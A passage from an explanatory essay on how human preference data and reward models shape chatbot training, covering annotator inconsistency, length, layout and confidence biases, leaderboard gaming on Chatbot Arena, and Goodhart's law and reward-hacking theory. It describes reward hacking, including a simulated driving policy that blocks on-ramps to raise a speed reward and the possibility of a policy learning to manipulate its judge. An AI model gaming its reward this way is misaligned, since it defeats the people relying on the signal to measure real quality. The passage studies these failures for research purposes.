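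Another reply is that developers could model the errors better, by estimating how reliable each annotator is or how difficult each comparison is and weighting the data accordingly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is possible, but argue that an annotator's answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. A more basic limitation is that developers can't distinguish a bias that everyone shares from a preference using comparisons alone. To detect the bias, they need extra information, such as the same pair in reversed order or a known correct answer.

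Attention checks help identify annotators who aren't reading, but attentive annotators can also be inconsistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses. They gave the top score in 46 of 48 attention checks, where the two responses were identical. When they later saw other pairs again in reversed order, they gave exactly the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases. However, they were judging similarity rather than preference, and the mismatches could be as small as one point.

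Screening annotators by background also looks unpromising, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Repeating some items would at least let researchers measure the inconsistency, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic version would add 5–10% to the cost of annotation.

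### Instability and disagreement

If annotators split evenly between two responses, half of them may firmly prefer A and half B, or all of them may be guessing. The two situations produce the same data. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the possibilities by writing a label as a sum:

label = true value + item difficulty + annotator tendency + momentary noise

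The last three terms are sources of error. An annotator without medical knowledge might always mark a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false, which is a lasting tendency. Someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is might mark that claim false once because they are tired, which is momentary noise. Asking the same person again helps distinguish lasting tendencies from noise.

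Some tasks may have no single true value, and Chew and colleagues extend their model to cases where the true value differs from person to person. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends the term "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different answers can't all be right.

Different annotators commonly agree on about 70% of comparisons. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) reports that average, and Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed at a similar rate. Agreement can be much higher on other tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967.

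The 70% figure is close to the 68% rate at which ten people agreed with their own earlier answers after three days. But the two figures come from different tasks, so their similarity doesn't show that individual inconsistency accounts for most of the disagreement between annotators. There is also evidence that some disagreement reflects real differences between people. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and could choose several labels if they were unsure. They chose a single label 83% of the time, and much of the variation was between people rather than within one person's answer.

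Li and colleagues likewise found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to rate them as less harmful. These differences were systematic but small, with personal traits explaining 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% including combinations of traits.

When annotators split evenly between two responses, a single reward model gives both roughly equal scores, whether the annotators are guessing or hold firm and opposite views. If they disagree because their values differ, collecting more answers won't resolve the disagreement, and either response would disappoint about half of them.

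Some annotators appear to disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give the same answers a month later, so a repeat test would not reveal the misunderstanding. Researchers would have to ask them what they thought they were judging.

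## What annotators reward besides quality

The second premise is that when one response is better, annotators tend to pick it. Even annotators who are perfectly consistent could choose the worse response. The South African example left open whether GPT-4's answer won because it was correct, longer or more cautious. To learn which of these matters, researchers have to vary one feature while keeping quality the same, or measure quality separately and adjust for it. They have tried this for length, layout, confident tone and familiar phrasing, and some studies separate the feature from quality much better than others.

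### Length

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, then corrected by hand any answer that didn't fit its description. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained deliberate errors of fact or language. One seriously wrong answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

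Crowd workers, 377 in all, compared the answers in pairs. Twenty "experts", who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries, judged 200 of the comparisons. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, with a tie counting as half a win. Their ratings imply these win rates for the first answer in each pair:

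| First answer against second answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words, against correct, 50 words | 67% | 68% |
| Correct, 100 words, against major errors, 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| Correct, 50 words, against major errors, 100 words | 42% | 69% |

Crowd workers and experts valued length about equally, but the experts penalised errors far more. Halving the length of a correct answer hurt its standing with crowd workers more than adding about three major errors did. The experts' figures are rough because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons. Part of the preference for length may be reasonable, since a 100-word answer has room for more advice, but preferring a long answer with major errors to a short correct one is harder to defend. Asking the crowd workers to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language did not significantly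 improve their evaluations, which suggests that many of them had not noticed the errors.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that annotators gave longer responses higher scores only up to the point where repetition became a problem.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared answers to questions; technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes; and synthetic dialogues. They grouped responses of nearly equal length from before and after RLHF and compared reward scores within each group. If RLHF had improved something other than length, the new responses should have scored higher than old ones of the same length.

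On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained after this adjustment, compared with 27% for the synthetic dialogues and 53% for Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is fragile because the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), so few groups contained many responses of both kinds. With a stronger KL penalty, which limited the growth in length, the share was 15%.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the base policy in 56% of comparisons, while ordinary RLHF beat it in 58%. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did as well as ordinary RLHF. Language models judged these comparisons in place of human annotators, and they may favour long responses themselves.

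Another test by Singhal and colleagues shows that length can't be the whole explanation. When they kept the longest of eight answers the base policy wrote to each WebGPT question, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. Answers from the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suspect the KL penalty is the reason, because padding a response with repetition would move the policy far from the base policy, while adding detail would not.

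Annotators had a small preference for length in the original data, choosing the longer WebGPT answer 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model was unsure about most of the training pairs, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer. When the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, its accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

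The same correction worked much better on Stack Exchange. The balanced reward model was still right 62% of the time, and the policy trained on it wrote shorter answers than the base policy. Those answers beat the ones from ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. Developers can therefore remove the incentive for length when the preference data contains enough information about something besides length.

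Later developers corrected for length, and some overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

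The oldest of the five reward models chose the correct answer no more often than chance when it was of normal length, but much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, by contrast, sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer to a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. A reward model's bias can therefore differ from that of the people whose choices it learned from.

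### Layout

Other studies look for features that winning responses share in existing preference data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks down the difference between two responses into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, controlling for the difference in word count.

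In votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, responses with headings, lists and bold text won 19 percentage points more often. In Community Alignment, a dataset about people's values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. Annotators differed most on this feature, and an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices would still score bullet points higher for those people.

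These figures don't show that layout caused the choices, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. Models that use more headings might also give better advice. The researchers controlled for length, but they didn't compare the same answer in two layouts, and they deliberately left out questions with objectively correct answers. Reward models can learn the association either way, because training only requires that headings predict which response wins.

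### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues varied tone by adding hidden instructions to the prompt. Some told the chatbot to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", while others told it to be cautious and uncertain. One group of crowd workers rated the responses overall, and another marked errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked about 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses that each group marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

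| Instruction to the chatbot | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, while the crowd workers found the fewest there. The researchers' checks are essential because the instructions changed more than tone. Cautious responses were also shorter and made fewer claims, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. The main weakness is that the researchers both proposed the hypothesis and supplied the reference judgements.

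The crowd workers' general impression of a response also affected how they judged its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that the same chatbot had written to a different prompt. The workers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though being off-topic doesn't make a response inaccurate. If a confident tone improves the general impression, it could also lead workers to overlook errors.

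Overall scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether confidence made responses seem better or better responses seemed more confident. Factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other chatbots of similar rated quality in the study. The chatbots also differed in many other ways, so the researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

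Fein and colleagues ran a cleaner test on reward models by adding only the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When the correct answer had this hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with the hedge. A reward model that favours confidence this strongly rewards a policy for sounding sure even when it is likely to be wrong.

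The researchers reduced this bias without retraining the models. They found the direction in each model's activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The reward models still scored direct answers higher on questions they got right, but now scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. The models evidently contained some information about their own uncertainty that the bias had masked.

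Annotators' preference for confidence varies between datasets. In Movva and colleagues' analysis, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and definitive answers gained 8 points on Reddit. In PRISM, where many conversations were about subjects such as abortion and religion, responses that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 points, but those that refused to express any opinion lost 14, so these annotators seem to have wanted a balanced discussion.

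### Familiar phrasing

Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and tend to believe text that is easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this makes annotators favour typical wording. They measured typicality by how probable a response was under a base model, one trained only to predict text. From HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated each response for both correctness and overall helpfulness, they took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings. They then fitted

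r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y) + noise

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, π₀(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the weight on typicality. If annotators didn't care about typicality, α would be zero. The estimates of α were 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07 with two base models. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a weight of 0.57 means a one-unit advantage in typicality raises the chance of winning from 50% to 64%.

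However, equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Typical sentences may be clearer, and a clear explanation deserves a higher helpfulness rating than a muddled one that is just as accurate. The correctness ratings also came from people, who may have missed errors. The result shows that typicality predicts ratings beyond correctness, but some of the preference for typical text could reflect a real benefit.

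Even a slight preference for typical wording can make a policy repetitive. When several responses are equally useful, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective raises each base probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales, where α is the strength of the preference for typical wording and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the base policy tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good joke 40% of the time. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the first joke's share rises to 69%. If α is four times β, the power is 5, and its share rises to 88%. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of α can't be used directly in this formula, because they estimated it from average probabilities per token and the formula uses the probability of a whole response.

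In their example, a chatbot tells the same joke five times in a row when someone keeps asking for a joke about coffee. An annotator who compares two jokes once can't see the repetition. Each choice might be sensible even as the policy trained on all of them becomes less useful to someone who wants variety.

*Verbalized Sampling* recovers some of this lost variety by asking the model for several responses with their probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that responses can also be too varied, depending on the model and the data.

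Reward models can also favour the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured whether a response was more probable under one language model than under a panel of others, and compared this with its reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A policy could therefore gain some reward by writing like a model that the reward model favours. They had removed the bias related to hedging by subtracting one direction, but could not remove this bias the same way.

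### When length and layout help the reader

The main objection to calling these preferences biases is that presentation is part of quality. Someone assembling furniture is better off with numbered steps than with a solid paragraph. A longer answer may include an important warning that a shorter one omits, and Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers can contain more information. If annotators prefer such answers because they are more useful, the second premise holds.

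People can also agree equally with two texts and still have good reason to prefer one. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) asked more than 100 disabled people to compare explanations of ableist language by GPT-4o with explanations drawn from other disabled people. Participants agreed with both about equally but preferred the AI's, citing its consistency and accessible style. Accessible writing helps readers who would otherwise struggle. Participants also valued the emotional depth of the human explanations, which a single preference would not record.

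A preference for length or layout is a bias only where it exceeds the help the feature gives readers. A controlled comparison can measure both the preference and the help. Suppose a researcher presents correct advice about chest tightness as a paragraph and as a list, with the same sentences in each. One group sees both versions and chooses between them. Other people each see one version, then say whether someone with this symptom should see a doctor and how soon. If most of the first group choose the list, and people who read the list also give better answers, the preference follows usefulness. If most choose the list but it doesn't improve understanding, speed or later decisions, the preference is for appearance.

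The researcher can then put a dangerous error in the list and leave the paragraph correct. If people still choose the list, they are putting layout ahead of correctness, and in medical advice, being easier to read can't make up for a dangerous error. Wu and Aji did something similar for length, using short correct answers and long wrong ones. The result depended on who was judging, because experts liked length as much as the crowd did but rarely let it outweigh major errors.

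Keeping content fixed is difficult when a language model does the rewriting, because the model may drop a qualification or add a claim. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) uses matched versions of complete scientific ideas to measure how style affects scores, though its judges are language models. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes isolating the effect of quality by assigning response templates at random, so that format no longer depends on content. But random templates most directly measure the effect of format, because format is what they change.

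### Votes on Chatbot Arena

In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots based on human preferences. A visitor enters any prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site fits a version of the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the chatbots by their scores. Visitors don't have to check facts or try out the advice, so a vote records which response someone liked after reading it. The votes cover the kinds of prompts that people bring to the site.

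In August 2024 the operators introduced style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ · (style of A − style of B)

Fitting the formula to all the votes estimates the models' strengths and the style weight γ together. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which is a log-odds of 0.41 or a lead of about 70 points. If A writes longer answers and the fit attributes 0.25 of the log-odds to length, the remaining 0.16 is attributed to strength. This reduces A's lead to about 27 points, and the fit predicts that A would win 54% of votes if both models wrote answers of the same length.

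Length had by far the largest effect of any feature the operators measured. When they controlled for style, small models such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. But the adjustment relies on ordinary votes, not comparisons between matched versions of the same answer. It can remove credit for length that helped the reader, and it doesn't correct for features the operators didn't measure, such as a flattering tone.

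In April 2025, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place. That score came from an "experimental chat version", which wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, and not from the model that Meta had released for download. The released model ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons and changed its rules.

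Controlling for style moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. If the released model had similar underlying ability, most of the experimental version's advantage came from things the adjustment didn't capture. But the two versions may have differed in usefulness, so we can't tell from their rankings how much of the gap was due to style.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, showed that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted multiple versions to the real site and found that a developer could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

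Luck alone would usually produce a much smaller gain. If ten identical versions each received 3,000 votes, random variation would put the best about 10 points above their true score, and new votes would gradually remove that lead. A gain of 100 points requires either far fewer votes or versions that visitors really rate differently. If the versions differ, the winner's lead will last, but it means only that the developer has found the version visitors like most. Whether that version is also more accurate or useful depends on the second premise.

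LMArena's operators replied that any developer could submit models for testing before release, and that one company's choice to submit more was not unfair to the others. They disputed the simulation and some of the figures, and saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use. This defence is reasonable if the goal is to find the chatbot that visitors prefer. It doesn't address the problem for readers who take the ranking as a measure of general ability and can't see how many versions a company tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that the site showed closed commercial models to voters more often and removed fewer of them, which gave their developers more data on what wins votes.

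The operators made style control the default in May 2025 and renamed the site Arena in January 2026. Style control doesn't adjust for everything else that voters reward. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's win rate on the site by 31 percentage points, often when the other response contained unsafe material. After they reversed such votes, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places. The new ranking depends on the researchers' view that the refusals were right, but it shows how much a model's position can depend on which votes researchers accept as good judgements.

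*compar:IA* (2026), which describes data from the French government's arena, similarly warns that the effect of style is hard to separate from what users really prefer, and that people may think better of a response because it arrived quickly. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that arena leaderboards measure how persuasive responses are to typical users. That is too strong as a general claim, since users who ask for a poem or a packing list can often judge the result well, but it is more plausible for questions whose answers they can't check by reading them.

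## What Goodhart's law says about optimising a proxy

The third premise is that human judgements still track quality after a reward model is trained on them and a policy is optimised against that model. Even if annotators usually choose the better response, the policy will produce responses that none of them saw, and the reward model's errors will partly determine what those responses are. Goodhart's law is the most common reason for expecting this premise to fail.

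### From monetary policy to reward models

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in circulation. If it restricts the money supply to hold down spending, banks and firms may find other ways to lend and pay, which would break the pattern. The popular wording, about a measure becoming a target, appeared in a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on auditing in British universities.

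Neither version implies that optimising a proxy lowers quality, because a proxy can become a poorer guide to quality while quality is still rising. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart's law" for any case where optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens, which often occur together.

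Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score selects for errors that raise the score as well as for real quality. If a reward model overrates some responses at random, the highest-scoring response out of 100 is probably one of those it overrated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which favours tall players over some shorter ones who play better.

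Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and quality. Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one. A reward model may extend that trend to answers of 3,000 words, which no annotator has judged. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), superficial features dominate the score in these unfamiliar cases.

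In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then write longer answers without adding information.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. For example, a company might tune a special version of its chatbot to win leaderboard votes. In preference training, the policy itself could be the adversary if it learned to manipulate its judge. According to the 2022 study, its models were too weak to do this, and its results might not hold for more capable ones.

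Each mechanism needs a different remedy. More comparisons reduce random error, but they don't help with 3,000-word answers unless annotators judge some answers of that length. Developers need pairs of answers that differ only in length or only in informativeness to separate the effects of the two. An adversary may adapt to any fixed remedy.

### Selection with normal errors

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a response's proxy score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2. The developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, this gives:

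| Responses drawn | Winner's proxy score | Winner's quality | Quality of the truly best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The winner's quality is half its score because quality and error vary equally and so contribute equally to a high score. A developer who took the score of 3.5 at face value would overestimate the response's quality, but a quality of 1.8 is still higher than that of about 96% of the responses the policy writes. Drawing more responses keeps improving the winner's quality.

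The developer could correct for the disappointment by halving every score, but the same response would still score highest. A correction changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. The developer could then discount the less reliable scores more heavily, which would favour a response with a slightly lower but more certain score.

### When errors have heavy tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. In a power law, for example, an error twice as large might be eight times rarer, whatever size you start from.

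Suppose quality is still normal, but the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. A response's expected quality is then about 1.0 if it scores 3, but only 0.4 if it scores 10 and 0.04, barely above average, if it scores 100. A response that scores 100 almost always has an enormous error, so a score that high carries little information about quality.

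*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches the same conclusion more generally. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If they follow a power law with a heavier tail than quality has, higher scores go with lower quality among the top-scoring responses. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the case where quality has the heavier tail "benign", because an extreme score then usually reflects real quality and optimisation remains useful.

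If a proxy's errors are independent of quality, a better response is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold on the proxy, so the average quality of the responses that pass can't fall below the base policy's average. Optimisation sometimes does make a policy worse than it was at the start, so in those cases there must be some link between error and quality.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

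Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the base policy, where the reward model should be more accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with heavy-tailed errors a policy can stay as close as the developer likes, earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward and gain almost nothing in quality. The argument runs as follows, taking the base policy's average score as 0:

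1. Pick a very high score t, which the base policy almost never reaches.
2. Change the policy so that a share 10/t of its responses score above t, and keep the relative frequencies of all other responses the same.
3. These responses add at least 10/t × t = 10 to the average score.
4. The KL cost is roughly 10/t times the logarithm of how many times more common these responses have become. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t rises.
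5. Only a share 10/t of responses has changed, so average quality hardly moves, provided that quality itself isn't heavy-tailed.

In the table, the base policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the power-law tail and e^(−t) under the exponential tail. The policy gains about 10 points or more in every row.

| Score t | New share of responses above t | KL cost, power law | KL cost, exponential |
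|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, favouring rarer responses increases the KL penalty so much that it still limits the policy. With the power law, the policy can gain the same 10 points with almost no penalty, or far more than 10 with a small one. Lowering the limit on KL divergence doesn't rule out such policies.

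This proof shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. At t = 1,000, the power-law base policy produces a suitable response once in a billion attempts, so a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the policy's own samples might never sample one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which could still allow quality to improve. A developer could also cap the reward, but this can cause other problems. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to make a huge loss smaller.

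They also proved a more hopeful result. If error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as the developer weakens the penalty. This can fail without independence, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality and none are heavy-tailed. Suppose quality is normal with variance 1, and scores are exactly right except for responses within one standard deviation of average quality, whose scores include noise with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the most extreme scores then go to these mediocre responses.

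Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, a small OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha, produce heavy-tailed scores. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. On random token sequences, the OpenAssistant scores also looked normal, but the Starling results were ambiguous.

They then searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's ordinary output and was extremely improbable. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points on average, with a KL divergence of about 13.

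Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be the main problem for these two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences and light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and quality better explains the over-optimisation that other researchers have measured. If so, the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

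### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also mislead without any random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that leave out some of what people value. In its example, the designer of a recommendation system cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. To represent limits on users' attention and screen space, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100.

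Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to 20 when every value is 5. If the system continues, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, and diversity and well-being fall to zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under stronger assumptions, omitting a single attribute from the proxy is enough to make the loss in overall value unlimited. More of every attribute must be better, and the attributes must compete for shared resources. Any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. The system must also keep optimising the same proxy to its limit.

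Some of this carries over to chatbots. A reply about chest tightness has limited space, so if warnings don't affect the reward, reassurance may gradually replace them. But many good qualities don't compete in this way. Correcting a false claim rarely makes an answer harder to read, and rewarding only clarity would not push the policy towards falsehood unless false answers were easier to make clear.

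They also found that changing the proxy during optimisation can prevent the loss. If the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most, and the system doesn't waste resources, small steps are certain to improve overall value. The designer can then reassess and choose a new proxy. Collecting fresh comparisons of the latest policy's responses could serve a similar purpose, as long as annotators notice what has got worse.

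### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe regardless of the path that optimisation takes. They call a proxy hackable if two policies π₁ and π₂ exist for which

J_proxy(π₁) > J_proxy(π₂) and J_true(π₁) < J_true(π₂)

where J is a policy's average reward. If there is no such pair, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

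"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

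Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can choose at random between actions, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and a set of policies that includes every small variation on at least one policy. The result also holds for the set of policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, because that set meets the assumption about small variations.

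An example with three responses shows how strict this standard is. Their quality is 3, 2 and 0, and their proxy scores are 3, 1 and 0, so the proxy ranks them correctly. A policy that always gives the middle response has a quality of 2 and a score of 1. A policy that alternates between the best and worst responses averages 1.5 on both. The proxy is hackable because the alternating policy scores higher but is worse. Yet a policy that fully optimised this proxy would always give the best response.

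For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a condition that the proof relied on but the theorem didn't state. The policies must not all fall on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. A developer choosing between 20 saved versions of a model has a finite set of policies, but the theorem guarantees only that some useful unhackable proxy exists, and the developer's reward model may not be one.

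### Proxies that work for the base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a less demanding definition of reward hacking. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars earned reward for high average traffic speed, which usually correlates with short journey times. The optimised policy blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

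A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a good correlation can break down. The base policy gives a good response 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a "hack" 2%. Their qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation between score and quality is 0.88 under the base policy, because the hack is so rare. Applying the usual formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β as the strength of the penalty, gives:

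| β | Share of good responses | Share of hacks | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Moderate optimisation mostly replaces mediocre responses with good ones. Stronger optimisation then replaces good responses with the hack, for a tiny gain in score.

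Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the change in quality. If ρ is the correlation under the base policy, and gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

gain in quality ≥ (1/ρ) · (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

χ² (chi-squared) also measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, taken over the new policy's responses, minus one. The theorem assumes that ρ is positive and that the new policy produces only responses that the base policy could also produce.

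In the earlier example with normal errors, ρ is 0.71. For the best of four responses, the formula guarantees a gain in quality of at least 0.32, but the actual average gain is 0.73. For the best of 16, the formula no longer guarantees any gain, yet the actual average gain rises to 1.25, so losing the guarantee doesn't mean that quality has begun to fall.

Chi-squared penalises raising the probability of rare responses much more heavily than KL does, because it uses the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. In the power-law example, raising t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces the KL divergence almost to zero but increases χ² from about 100,000 to 100 million. A chi-squared penalty would therefore discourage the policies that the KL penalty allows.

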